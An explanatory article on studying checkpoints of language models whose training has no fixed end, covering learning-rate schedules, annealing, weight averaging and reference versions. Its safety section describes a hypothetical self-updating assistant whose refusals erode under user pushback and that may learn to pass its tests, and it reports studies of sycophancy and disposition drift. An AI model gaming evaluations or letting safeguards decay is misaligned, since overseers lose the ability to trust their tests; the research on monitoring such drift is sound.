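# Checkpoint Analysis of Models That Never Finish Training

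## Training without a final model, and what checkpoint analysis needs

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random weights, runs examples through the network and computes a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network did. For a language model, the loss at each position in a text is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, and these values are averaged over many positions in many texts. The loss at one position is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and zero if it gave that token a probability of one.

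A training step changes the weights slightly so as to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. In its simplest form the rule is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is all the weights at step $t$, the gradient $\nabla \ell(w_t)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. Large runs use more elaborate rules, but they also have a learning rate, which the developer raises and lowers on a schedule. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers need checkpoints to restart after a crash, and researchers compare them to find out when and how a model gained an ability.

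That comparison usually extends to the model's internals. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes, layer by layer, as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts a concept and also causally affects how the model expresses it. A standard example is a direction associated with refusal. Pushing a chat model's activations along it makes the model decline more requests. A circuit is a part of the network's computation in which a few connected components jointly produce some behaviour. The best-known case is the induction circuit, which needs two attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to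 another). Given "A B C A B", the circuit finds the earlier B and copies what followed it, so the model predicts C. A mechanism, more loosely, is any set of model parts that together perform an identified function, usually written down as a circuit diagram.

### Runs with and without a planned end

In a conventional run, the developer decides the number of steps in advance. The common cosine schedule requires this because it lowers the learning rate from its peak along a cosine curve that must reach the bottom on the last step. Lowering the learning rate so that the weights settle is called annealing. When training ends, the developer freezes the weights, then tests and ships the model. Any better model that follows is a new product with its own tests. The obvious goal of checkpoint analysis for such a run is to explain the final model.

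An open-ended trajectory is a sequence of checkpoints from training that has no planned last step. Continual pretraining, in which a developer keeps extending the long initial phase of training on general text, can produce one. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, began training a model with 8 billion weights on the premise that its engineers did not fully know the best recipe. It took the same approach at 32 billion, starting training with heavy instrumentation and making changes during the run as evidence came in. The log of one stretch of the smaller run, Marin's *Tootsie 8B phoenix cooldown ("starling")*, illustrates what an analyst would face. The engineers trained on one data mix to 3.7 trillion tokens, then lowered the learning rate on higher-quality data until 4.8 trillion. They raised the rate back to its peak over 2,000 steps and continued on a different mix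 that was half new material. Later they began lowering the rate again on yet another mix, with a bigger batch and an extra term in the loss. Because of a mistake in the preceding run, this last phase started from a slightly earlier checkpoint than intended, so the history forks. The run did eventually stop, but it counts as open-ended because nobody could have said partway through where it would end.

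Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedules produce open-ended trajectories even when the developer does not plan to train forever. The developer raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* that the constant-rate stretch is a main branch that can in principle continue indefinitely. Whenever the developer wants a usable model, they branch off a short side run with a falling learning rate. In the paper's experiments, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, a side run of around 10 per cent of the training time was enough, and the result did not depend much on the exact share.

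In a WSD run, the loss stays high through the constant-rate stretch and then drops sharply. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the loss landscape resembles a steep valley with a river at the bottom. In this picture, a high learning rate makes the weights bounce between the hillsides while they move quickly downstream. When the rate falls, the weights settle near the river, and the progress they had already made shows up in the loss. The researchers prove that this picture yields the observed behaviour under stated assumptions, and they reproduce most of the effect in a toy model that predicts each word from the one before. This matters for checkpoint analysis because most checkpoints from a WSD run are unannealed, meaning they were saved while the weights were still bouncing.

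The remaining case is a product that its developer retrains on live use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) describes an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. By contrast, a chatbot that "remembers" earlier conversations produces no new checkpoints, because its memory feature looks up stored text without changing the weights. According to the article, continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models, though narrower versions exist. The code-editor company Cursor, for example, retrains a model on its users' behaviour.

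### The methods

"Developmental interpretability" has two meanings. In the broad sense, it covers any study of how internal structure forms over training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) uses it this way, and compares studying a finished network to anatomy and studying its checkpoints to embryology. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, the research group that coined the term, would rather call this "interpretability over time" and keep "developmental interpretability" for a particular procedure. Ordinary training is hard to describe, so researchers model it with an idealised Bayesian learner, which is easy to describe but hard to run. They use singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function, to predict what that learner does and to build measurement tools. They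 then apply the predictions and tools to real training and look for the predicted phenomena.

The phenomena in question are phase transitions, which loosely means rapid changes from one kind of internal solution to another. In singular learning theory, the term refers more strictly to a shift of the Bayesian posterior (the distribution over weights that the data supports) from one region of weights to another as data accumulates. The working conjecture is that the two coincide in practice, but the theory does not automatically apply to training, because a posterior spreads over all possible weights while a training run follows a single path through them. When the group set out the programme in 2023, it hoped to understand a finished network by understanding its transitions one at a time and adding them up. It also had a practical reason to study models throughout training, because its main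 instrument gives a single number per model, and tracking that number over thousands of steps gives far more information than measuring it once.

That instrument is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which roughly measures how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. A low value means a degenerate region, where many small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided the run wherever the LLC curve went flat, which gave five stages. In the first four, they found that the model learned which word tends to follow which, then common short phrases, then one half of the induction circuit and then the other. They found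 nothing notable in the fifth. The method is attractive because nobody has to know in advance what to look for, though interpreting the changes afterwards is separate work.

Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find which features or circuits differ. Its most-discussed tool is the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary of features trained jointly on the activations of several models or checkpoints, so that researchers can follow one feature across all of them. Researchers first used diffing largely to compare a base model with its fine-tuned descendant, but several groups have since applied crosscoders to pretraining checkpoints. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature that looks new may be an old one whose direction has rotated during continued training, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish the two cases.

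Finally, circuit tracking measures an identified mechanism at successive checkpoints. Most circuit research has not done this. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the typical study examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint, so a circuit found in one small model may not exist in the next size up or a thousand steps earlier. Tracking is worthwhile because circuits can change during training. Kendiukhov reviews work on how models absorb facts during continual pretraining, in which a rough, unstable circuit forms quickly, then reaches a turning point after which its layout settles and further training only refines it. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the components carrying out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists.

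### Four ways in which the methods rely on an endpoint

Nearly all checkpoint analysis methods were developed on training runs that had already finished, and they rely on that. They assume that the weights have settled and that the distribution of the training data stayed the same. They also compare checkpoints with the final model and name stages of training by what those stages led to.

The LLC is defined at a local minimum of the loss, a point from which no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this but run their estimator at every checkpoint anyway. Earlier work had recovered the coefficient of a nearby minimum from trained weights, and their own estimates stayed stable as long as the estimator kept close enough to the checkpoint. But their model was very small, and it would be rash to assume the same of a large model in the constant-rate stretch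 of a WSD run, where, on the river-valley picture, the weights sit some way up a hillside. Wen and colleagues observed loss patterns that fit this picture. Along the straight line between two checkpoints from the constant-rate stretch, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would if the two sat on opposite slopes. Between two checkpoints from the decay phase, it fell steadily. Model diffing makes no formal assumption about minima, but it has a similar problem, because two unannealed checkpoints differ partly in what the model has learned and partly in where its weights happened to bounce between the slopes.

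The final model's role as a reference point is most explicit in progress measures, which are numbers computed from a model's internals that rise gradually while a mechanism is still forming. The classic example comes from small networks that learn modular addition. They memorise the training examples early, do badly on new ones for a long time and then improve abruptly. Researchers took apart the finished network, found that it adds using trigonometric identities, and measured how much of that machinery was present at each earlier checkpoint. It had been growing throughout the apparent standstill. This method depends on having a finished network. Biderman and colleagues want the field to move from explaining models afterwards to predicting them, but even their easiest goal, forecasting some property "before the run finishes", assumes that the run will finish. On an open-ended trajectory,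 the analyst could use the newest checkpoint in place of the final one, but the reference point would then change with every release. A history of the model written in March may need rewriting in June because the heads that carried out the function in March no longer do.

Stage names have a similar weakness. Hoogland and colleagues describe their third stage, steps 6,500 to 8,500, as the formation of "previous-token heads" belonging to the induction circuit. They identify the two relevant heads by their eventual role in that circuit, which was complete only by about step 17,000. Someone watching live at step 7,000 would have seen the LLC falling and a few heads attending more to the preceding token. An informed observer might have guessed the rest, since induction circuits were already familiar from other small models, but would have had no such basis for guessing at a mechanism nobody had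 described before. Hoogland and colleagues' fifth stage ends only because training ended, and in a longer run it might have turned out to be the start of a further change.

The LLC is defined for a loss averaged over a fixed distribution of text. If the developer changes the data mix, the loss landscape changes, and the same weights can get a different LLC before any further training. Hoogland and colleagues did not face this problem because they trained on one corpus throughout, but it would have come up several times in the Marin run. Wen and colleagues say that their work on continued training does not address strong shifts in the data. When a feature appears soon after a change of mix, it is hard to tell whether the new data caused it or it was about to appear anyway. In a product that learns from its users, the distribution also depends on the model, since what people type depends on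 what the model said to them last time.

### Why this matters for safety

Safety testing also assumes a fixed model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a routine in which a government testing body receives a model from the developer, tests it, and writes a report, and the model then ships. The report is informative because people use the same model that the body tested. CodeBot, however, changes after testing, even without an attacker. Users sometimes push back when it refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons. A system that updates on user satisfaction learns that pushback usually comes from honest people, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less. Continuous testing is the obvious remedy, but the model also learns from the tests and may learn to pass them.

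Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues generalize this in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They describe a deployed system by an internal state that each interaction updates, and project that state onto a profile of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). A conventional evaluation measures this profile once, at release. They want evaluators to map the profiles a system can reach and forecast how a given instance's profile will change. To map the profiles, they propose sandboxes that put a system through long sequences of simulated use, pausing its learning at intervals to test it. To forecast changes, they propose monitors trained on the trajectories from these sandboxes.

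Their scope only partly overlaps with checkpoint analysis. They include systems that adapt through the conversation or stored memory, whose weights never change, and they exclude a provider's ordinary new releases because these lack continuous, autonomous adaptation. A developer who ships an updated checkpoint every few weeks falls outside their definition but still has a version of the problem, because each release in principle needs the full set of tests again.

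They acknowledge two ways the plan could fail. If the learning dynamics are chaotic, tiny differences in state grow until forecasts are worthless, as with long-range weather. The dynamics may also have several attractors, regions into which nearby trajectories settle. In that case, every sandbox run might end somewhere harmless only because none started in the wrong place. Either way, no number of good trajectories can rule out a danger that a single bad one would prove. They call for work on existing systems to find out whether real systems behave like this.

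Checkpoint analysis could offer a shortcut around behavioural tests, which only sample from an enormous space of inputs. The Oxford article suggests that if researchers knew, say, the fifty features that implement refusal, they could check those features after every batch of updates and catch a safeguard decaying before the model's behaviour changed. The article also says that the tools for this do not exist, because interpretability methods describe a static network and nobody has a mature way to check whether a feature survived the last million updates. The survey's account of the evidence points the same way, though these sources are not fully independent. Fazl Barez is an author of the survey and of both position papers, and Pacchiardi and colleagues credit him with the Oxford article too. The survey describes a complete loop in which developers monitor some internal quantity at each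 checkpoint, intervene when it leaves a range they fixed beforehand, and then test again. Barez and colleagues know of no published system that runs the whole loop at scale, and nearly all the early-warning results they review came from analysing saved checkpoints after training had stopped.

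## Preparing checkpoints saved at a high learning rate

If Wen and colleagues' river-valley account is right, part of the difference between two unannealed checkpoints comes only from the weights bouncing between the valley's sides. The size of that part depends on the learning rate, and we can see how in a model with a single weight.

### One weight in a bowl

Give the weight $w$ the loss $hw^2/2$. The best value is zero, and the curvature $h$ sets how steeply the loss rises on either side. The true gradient at $w$ is $hw$. Training estimates it from a small batch, so each step adds a fresh random error with mean zero and variance $s^2$. With learning rate $r$, one step is

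$$w_{t+1} = w_t - r(hw_t + s\xi_t) = (1-rh)\,w_t - rs\,\xi_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is a random number with mean zero and variance one. The factor $1-rh$ pulls the weight back towards zero and the noise knocks it away again. After a while the two balance, and the variance $V$ of the weight stops changing from step to step. The noise does not depend on where the weight is, so the variances add, and $V = (1-rh)^2V + r^2s^2$. Solving for $V$ gives

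$$V = \frac{rs^2}{h(2-rh)}$$

as long as $rh$ lies between 0 and 2. This weight has nothing left to learn, because its average position is already the best one. With $h = s = 1$, two learning rates compare as follows.

| | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the weight, $V$ | 0.053 | 0.005 |
| Extra loss from bouncing, $hV/2$ | 0.026 | 0.0025 |
| Typical difference between two checkpoints saved far apart, $\sqrt{2V}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |
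| Steps until the weight has half forgotten an old position | 7 | 69 |

Two checkpoints from the run with the high learning rate differ by about 0.32 even though the model learned nothing between them. Cutting the learning rate tenfold cuts the variance about tenfold but the difference only about threefold.

This noise adds up across weights, even if it looks harmless in one. If a model has 10,000 such directions, two high-rate checkpoints lie about 32.4 apart. If the model also learned something between them and moved 5 units along a flat direction, the distance becomes 32.8. An analyst tracking distance would miss the learning, and one looking for changed parts would find 10,000 meaningless changes. With the low-rate noise, the same 5 units would raise the distance from 10.0 to 11.2, a visible but still small increase.

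Bouncing also leaves a misleading pattern over time. Checkpoint 2 enters the change from checkpoint 1 to 2 and the change from 2 to 3 with opposite signs, so under pure bouncing the two changes have a correlation of −0.5. Something that strengthened between the January and February checkpoints will tend to weaken again by March, which could easily be mistaken for a mechanism that formed and then dissolved. A simple check is to compare checkpoints one, two, four and eight saves apart. Once the gap is long enough that a weight's value no longer depends on its earlier one, the difference due to bouncing stays the same at every gap, whereas the difference due to steady learning keeps growing.

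The high learning rate adds noise, but it also moves the model down the river faster. If we add a second weight along which the loss falls with a constant slope of 1, we get the simplest river valley in Wen and colleagues' paper. Each step moves that weight by $r$, so 1,000 steps move it 100 units at the high rate and 10 at the low one. For a straight river, and under assumptions about the curvature, Wen and colleagues prove that progress follows the sum of the learning rates over all steps, while the extra loss from bouncing rises linearly with the rate.

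They also guess at which knowledge lies in the steep directions. They trained a very small model on an invented language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and the model must predict a name from a city. At the optimum, the total curvature belonging to a city equals the probability that two random residents have different names. A city where nearly everyone is called Ken is therefore flat, and a city with many common names is steep. High-rate training taught this model the near-certain answers, and lowering the rate mostly improved its probabilities for the uncertain ones. If real models behave similarly, an analyst can trust an unannealed checkpoint's facts more than the exact probabilities it gives to open-ended continuations. That is a reason to include both factual and open-ended text in a probe set (the fixed inputs on which an analyst measures every version)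 and to report the results separately.

### Where the bowl stops working

The formula gives no finite variance once $rh$ reaches 2, which happens at a curvature of 20 when $r = 0.1$. At a curvature of 19, the variance is 0.053, the same as at a curvature of 1, but the weight changes sign at almost every step and the extra loss is 19 times as large. Above a curvature of 20, each step overshoots by more than the last.

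Real training runs are close to this limit much of the time. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, on models with 43 to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation, added a term to cancel any downward curvature, and simulated further training on the same batches at a range of learning rates. At many checkpoints the simulation exploded at about the run's actual learning rate, while the real run continued normally. So the bowl explains why the weights bounce but doesn't predict how far they move in the steepest directions, where something in the real loss contains them. The effect was absent when batches were small. The researchers also found slight downward curvature throughout, under every schedule they tried, so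 even the average position of a bouncing model is probably not a true minimum.

In these experiments, lowering the learning rate usually moved the explosion point above the new rate, and training was then stable in the ordinary sense. In some runs the explosion point later sank back to the reduced rate, but after a large enough cut it stayed well above the rate for the rest of the run. A checkpoint saved shortly after a modest cut may therefore be in a temporary state, so "annealed" should mean that the rate went close to zero.

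### What annealing changes

If annealing only removed the bouncing, it would be a harmless cleaning step. Several measurements show that it does more than that.

Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied the cooldown itself in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*. They took one checkpoint of a 210-million-parameter model, saved before any cooldown, and cooled it down many times, varying the shape of the learning rate schedule and the order of the data. For each shape they trained nine models, one per data order, and split the loss into variance and bias. Variance is how much higher the nine models' average loss is than the loss of the single model obtained by averaging their weights. Bias is how much higher that averaged model's loss is than the loss of a reference model that had a much longer cooldown. Shapes that cut the rate sharply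 at the start gave low variance and high bias, while shapes that kept it high for longer gave the reverse. The best results came from a compromise, such as dropping at once to 70 per cent of the old rate and then falling linearly to zero.

Forks from the same checkpoint thus end in different places even when the learning rate has decayed to zero, and how much they differ depends on the recipe. Dremov and colleagues wanted the lowest loss. An analyst wants a fork that represents the checkpoint it came from, which may be a reason to accept slightly higher loss in exchange for low variance. Nobody in this literature seems to have tuned a cooldown for that purpose.

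They also found direct signs that the weights were bouncing. At the start of the cooldown, each new gradient pointed slightly against the running average of earlier gradients, as it would if the weights kept overshooting. By the end, new gradients pointed slightly in the same direction as the average.

The cooldown also changed how well the model did on different parts of its training data. The researchers tested models on their own training batches in the original order. The unannealed model did markedly better on the batches it had seen most recently. The annealed models did better overall, and their advantage on recent data had a U shape, because the last steps, at a learning rate near zero, barely changed the model. This is a problem for an open-ended run, because if the developer changes the data mix shortly before a save, an unannealed checkpoint will lean towards the new mix more than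 an annealed one would.

The cooldown's effect on features is much less clear. Dremov and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the next token directly from one layer's activations, every 1,000 steps through the cooldown. The probes improved at every layer, most at the last ones. The researchers say this led them to no useful conclusion about mechanisms and suggest model diffing as a next step.

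There is better evidence about geometry. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, investigated why longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, a short round of further training on narrower data. They suspected the cause was sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. Sharpness takes too much computation to measure directly in a large model, so they estimated it by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In both WSD models they tested, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion), sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply as soon as the learning rate began to fall.

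They then fine-tuned SmolLM3 from successive pretraining checkpoints, always for the same number of steps. The loss of general ability from fine-tuning was fairly steady across checkpoints until the learning rate decayed, then jumped. Feature drift, their term for the angle between the main directions of the activations before and after fine-tuning, followed the same pattern at the four layers they plotted. The timing is striking because the developer chose when the decay began. But the researchers describe the evidence as correlational, and most of their experiments used models with 1 to 3 billion weights.

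The bowl suggests why settling and sharpening go together. If the curvature $h(x)$ varies with the position $x$ along the river, the term $h(x)w^2/2$ has a slope of $h'(x)w^2/2$ in that direction. For a bouncing weight, $w^2$ averages $V$, so bouncing pushes the model towards wider parts of the valley with a force proportional to $V$. Cutting the learning rate tenfold removes most of that push and raises the stability limit on curvature from 20 to 200, so little keeps the model out of narrow places. This argument comes only from a toy model, but it agrees with what Rofin and colleagues measured. It also means that annealing does more than remove noise from the model.

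For coarse comparisons, it often does not matter whether checkpoints have been annealed. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) studied how long learning-rate warmup should last. They compared warmup durations on unannealed models with 100 million weights, then forked 128 branches and lowered the learning rate to zero over 5,000 steps to check the ranking. The order stayed the same for 202 of 223 pairs, and the best duration stayed the best in 22 of 30 groups. Where the best duration changed, the new one was usually longer, at the higher peak learning rates.

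Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar check on eight ways of training a 150-million-weight model repeatedly on the same small corpus. Seven of the eight losses moved by 0.017 or less when the learning rate decayed, but the eighth fell from 3.995 to 3.909. That recipe replaced 15 per cent of the input tokens with random ones and also trained the model to predict tokens up to five places ahead. Before the decay it was barely better than ordinary training, which had a loss of 4.015. Afterwards it was clearly better, and it had also overtaken another recipe. Chen and colleagues take the result as support for comparing unannealed checkpoints, which is fair for seven of their eight cases. But someone tracking a single model could be misled, because the eighth model's unannealed loss largely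 failed to reflect what it had learned, and nothing in that loss indicated this.

Both checks concern rankings by loss, so they don't show whether a circuit or feature found in an unannealed checkpoint would still be there after annealing.

### Reading the raw checkpoint

An analyst has roughly four ways to proceed. The one that takes the least computing is to use the checkpoint as it is, with no further training. This is also the only option for an outsider who has the weights but neither the data nor the computing power to continue the run. When a developer releases updated weights without annealing them, as CodeBot's imagined makers do, the raw checkpoint is the model people use, including any effects of the bouncing.

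The approach works best when all the checkpoints come from the same constant rate, because they are then equally noisy and a difference larger than the usual noise is meaningful. It can fail badly when the rate changed during training. The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) documents the training of a model with 70 billion weights on about 12 trillion tokens. The team planned to lower the rate to zero on a cosine schedule, but during the run they saw that the loss and the overall size of the weights stopped changing once the rate was below 1 per cent of its peak. They held it at that floor for the rest of pretraining, then trained for a further phase at a low, constant rate. These were good choices for training the model.

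But a cosine schedule falls to half its peak rate midway through training and to about 15 per cent three quarters of the way through. In the one-weight bowl, the noise between neighbouring checkpoints shrinks as the rate falls. Two late checkpoints would look more alike than two early ones even if the model were learning just as fast, and an analyst could mistake this for the model settling into its final form. Sharpness and fragility under fine-tuning may also shift, for the reasons Rofin and colleagues give. Anyone who reads raw checkpoints from such a run should list the learning rate beside every measurement and be suspicious of any trend that follows it.

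### Training an annealed fork

The alternative that developers know best is the annealed fork, a short side run with a falling learning rate. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at full scale. The main run of the 8-billion-weight model kept a constant learning rate, while three forks ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, each after 100,000 steps of decay. At about 2.1 million tokens a step, each fork used about 210 billion tokens. The last fork became the official end of the first phase of pretraining, so only the first two were extra, and together they added less than 7 per cent to the tokens used in that phase. Benchmark scores rose quickly in every fork as soon as the decay began. Because the forks share a main run and a recipe, their scores can be plotted on one curve, which makes a set of forks valuable for tracking progress.

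The extra compute depends on how often the analyst forks and for how long. Forking at ten evenly spaced points, with each fork a tenth as long as the run so far (the share that worked for Wen and colleagues), would add 55 per cent to the run's compute. If the run never ended, these forks would keep getting longer. A fixed length, as in LLM-jp-4, keeps the compute per fork constant, but a longer fork might give better results. In Liu and colleagues' preliminary experiments, on a smaller model over 500,000 steps, results kept improving with longer decays across the whole range they tried. There is no length at which a fork has clearly finished settling, so its length should be recorded with the measurement.

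Wen and colleagues warn against starting to decay the learning rate just after a spike in the loss. Dremov and colleagues restored the state of the optimiser (the running averages it keeps alongside the weights) and found that resetting it made their better cooldown shapes perform slightly worse. An outsider without that state can still fork, but the result will be somewhat worse. The order of the data also affects where a fork lands, so the analyst can run a second fork from the same checkpoint to see how much of a difference between releases comes from forking alone.

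A more basic problem is that an annealed fork is a different model from the one being served, unless the developer serves that fork. It has seen extra data. By Wen and colleagues' result on progress, a fork whose learning rate falls linearly to zero travels about half as far down the river as the main run does in the same number of steps. The fork probably sits in a sharper region, and the SmolLM3 evidence suggests that its features move more with further training. If a fork refuses a harmful request, that is only indirect evidence about the raw model that users talk to. Likewise, if the developer ships annealed forks, the raw main run provides only indirect evidence about them.

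The main run can also continue from the end of a fork. Wen and colleagues' simplified schedule, WSD-S, raises the learning rate again from the annealed checkpoint instead of returning to where the fork began. In their tests, with budgets of 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, this gave lower loss than the ordinary schedule because it kept the progress made during the decay. The second phase of LLM-jp-4 likewise started from the last fork, on a corpus with more mathematics and code. This gives an analyst annealed checkpoints on the main line without extra training. However, the run then alternates between high and decaying learning rates, so only checkpoints from the same point in the cycle are comparable.

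### Averaging weights over a window

Averaging tries to remove the bouncing without moving the model anywhere new. In the bowl, the mean of ten checkpoints saved far apart has a tenth of the variance of one, so at $r = 0.1$ it comes to 0.0053, nearly the same as a single checkpoint at $r = 0.01$. Averaging every step does even better. Over a long window of $n$ consecutive steps the variance of the mean is about

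$$\frac{s^2}{h^2 n}$$

and the learning rate has dropped out. With $h = s = 1$, a window of 1,000 steps gives 0.001 at either rate, and the model still makes its fast progress along the river. The formula only holds when the window is much longer than $1/(rh)$ steps, which in very flat directions can be longer than anyone is willing to wait.

Keeping a running average of the weights during training adds little overhead. Averaging after training depends on how many checkpoints were kept, and most public runs save them infrequently. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which averaging improved models trained at high rates, including one in which a constant rate with suitable averaging beat the cosine schedule. Dremov and colleagues ran four cooldowns from one checkpoint, each on a separate portion of data, and averaged the resulting models. The average beat the individual models for every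 cooldown shape, but a single longer run on the same data beat all the averages.

Averaging checkpoints is only meaningful if they lie in the same valley, which is easy to test by measuring the loss halfway between them. At the midpoint of two independent positions in the bowl, the expected extra loss is half of what it is at either end. Wen and colleagues saw such a dip between constant-rate checkpoints 5 billion tokens apart. If the loss at the midpoint is higher than at both ends, the checkpoints do not belong in the same average, and the higher loss is itself a finding about the run. Even when there is a dip, averaging has other problems. If the valley curves, the average lands on the slope inside the bend. The average also lags, since it describes the model roughly half a window ago, and it smears any sudden change across the whole window. For dating the onset of a mechanism, that could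 be worse than the noise.

There is also a theoretical case for averaging that doesn't depend on lower loss. Cai and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Jeremy Cohen and others, the central flow, which is a differential equation for the time-averaged path of a network training at the edge of stability. If the averaged path follows a fairly simple law while the raw path jumps around it, the averaged path is the natural one to describe when studying how the model develops. By the toy argument above, averaging also preserves the effect of the bouncing, which pushed the run towards wider valleys. An annealed fork removes that push and so departs from the path the run took. Averages therefore have the stronger case for tracking development, and forks for measuring what the model could do as a finished product, though nobody has served either kind of model.

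### Sampling the neighbourhood

The last option is to treat the checkpoint as one draw from a cloud, instead of looking for one representative set of weights. The analyst makes more draws, measures each, and reports the spread along with the middle. The most faithful way to make them is to continue training from the checkpoint several times, at the same learning rate but with different data. In the bowl at $r = 0.1$, 50 steps are enough to remove 99 per cent of the effect of a weight's starting position, so ten continuations of 50 steps give ten nearly independent draws for 500 steps of training. The weights hardly move along the flat directions in that time, so the draws keep what the model has learned there.

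Continuations take much less compute than forking and leave the model close to the one in training, but every measurement must then be repeated ten times. This adds little work for a benchmark or a probe, but it may be impractical for a method that trains a new feature dictionary on each model. Continuations also need the training data and the optimiser state, and they keep the bias towards recent batches that Dremov and colleagues found in raw checkpoints.

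Analysts without those things can add random noise to the weights, as Rofin and colleagues did for their sharpness measure. But while $rh$ is small, the training cloud in the bowl has variance of about $rs^2/(2h)$, so with equal gradient noise it is narrower in steeper directions. Noise of equal size in every direction therefore pushes the model too far up the steep sides and causes damage that training would not. The sampler behind the LLC avoids this by using the gradient, although it is biased at an unannealed checkpoint. Any of these samplers explores only the weights around one moment in the run, so analysts can use it to check whether a difference is larger than the bouncing, but not to predict what the model would become if it settled.

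## Choosing a reference version and a unit of noise

How much a model seems to have changed can depend on which version it is compared with. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice, after which it refused 62 per cent of clearly harmful requests. The original model had refused 87 per cent, so the drop was 25 points. A copy fine-tuned on correct medical advice refused 79 per cent, and measured against that copy the drop was only 16 points. Both drops are rough estimates because the test had only 35 questions.

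*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which follows linguistic features through pretraining, includes the final checkpoint in every comparison. If training never ends, an analyst needs another reference version, and also needs to know how large a difference between checkpoints would appear if nothing had changed.

### Substitutes for the final model

Engineers who monitor incoming data for changes have faced a similar choice for longer. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of their methods, distinguishes fixed reference windows, which stay in place until someone resets them, from sliding ones, which move with the data. For checkpoints, the equivalents are a fixed early anchor and the previous version.

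A fixed anchor could be the first release, or the last checkpoint that passed a full set of safety tests. It is good for catching slow change, because small steps away from it add up, but poor for dating change, since a difference from the anchor may have arisen at any time after it. It also becomes less useful once nothing of its internal arrangement remains in the model, because later rearrangements then all look equally different from it. Analysts can then move the anchor. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) does this when it compares the first training stage of an open model with the model's untrained weights, and part of the second stage with the last checkpoint of the first. It helps to measure the new anchor directly against the old one, so that measurements from before and after the move can be connected.

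Comparing a model with the previous version ties a change to a single update, which is what a developer needs when deciding whether to ship that update. But suppose each release is one percentage point less well behaved than the last. Kaplan's most precise test could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points, so it would usually miss the change between one release and the next. A comparison with a fixed anchor could detect the drift after three or four releases.

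A version at a fixed distance back, say ten releases or 20,000 steps, is a compromise. Some slow change accumulates over the gap, the reference never goes out of date, and measurements taken at different times are comparable because the gap stays the same. But the distance is hard to choose. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) describes a method that leaves a gap between the two samples it compares and misses some changes if the user sets the gap badly. A change that appears and reverses within the gap is invisible, and a very slow one may still be too small to see.

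Using a panel of past versions avoids relying on a single distance between checkpoints. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, show why one distance may not be enough. They followed 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages and recorded, for each of 240 short moral stories, how far a model gave up its verdict when a user disagreed. They then tested how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern across the stories predicted a later one's, beyond what the model's behaviour without pressure already predicted. A score of 0 means the earlier pattern adds nothing, and 1 means it predicts the later one perfectly.

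In the middle of K2-Horizon 3.7B's training, each checkpoint's pattern predicted the next one's with a median score of 0.60 but predicted little of the released model's. An analyst who compared only neighbouring checkpoints would have thought the pattern would last. In OLMo-3 7B, comparing neighbours located a break exactly. The pattern at step 45,000 of one training stage predicted the pattern at the stage's end, step 47,684, with a score of 0.90, but the pattern at the stage's end predicted that of the next stage's first checkpoint with a score of only 0.09.

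Huang and Cai compared every pair among 85 OLMo-3 7B checkpoints, which is the fullest form of a panel. They also repeated the analysis with the end of pretraining as the target instead of the released model. The pattern still did not settle during pretraining, so their choice of endpoint had not created the result. Anyone studying an open-ended trajectory can likewise repeat an analysis against a second reference to see whether the conclusion holds.

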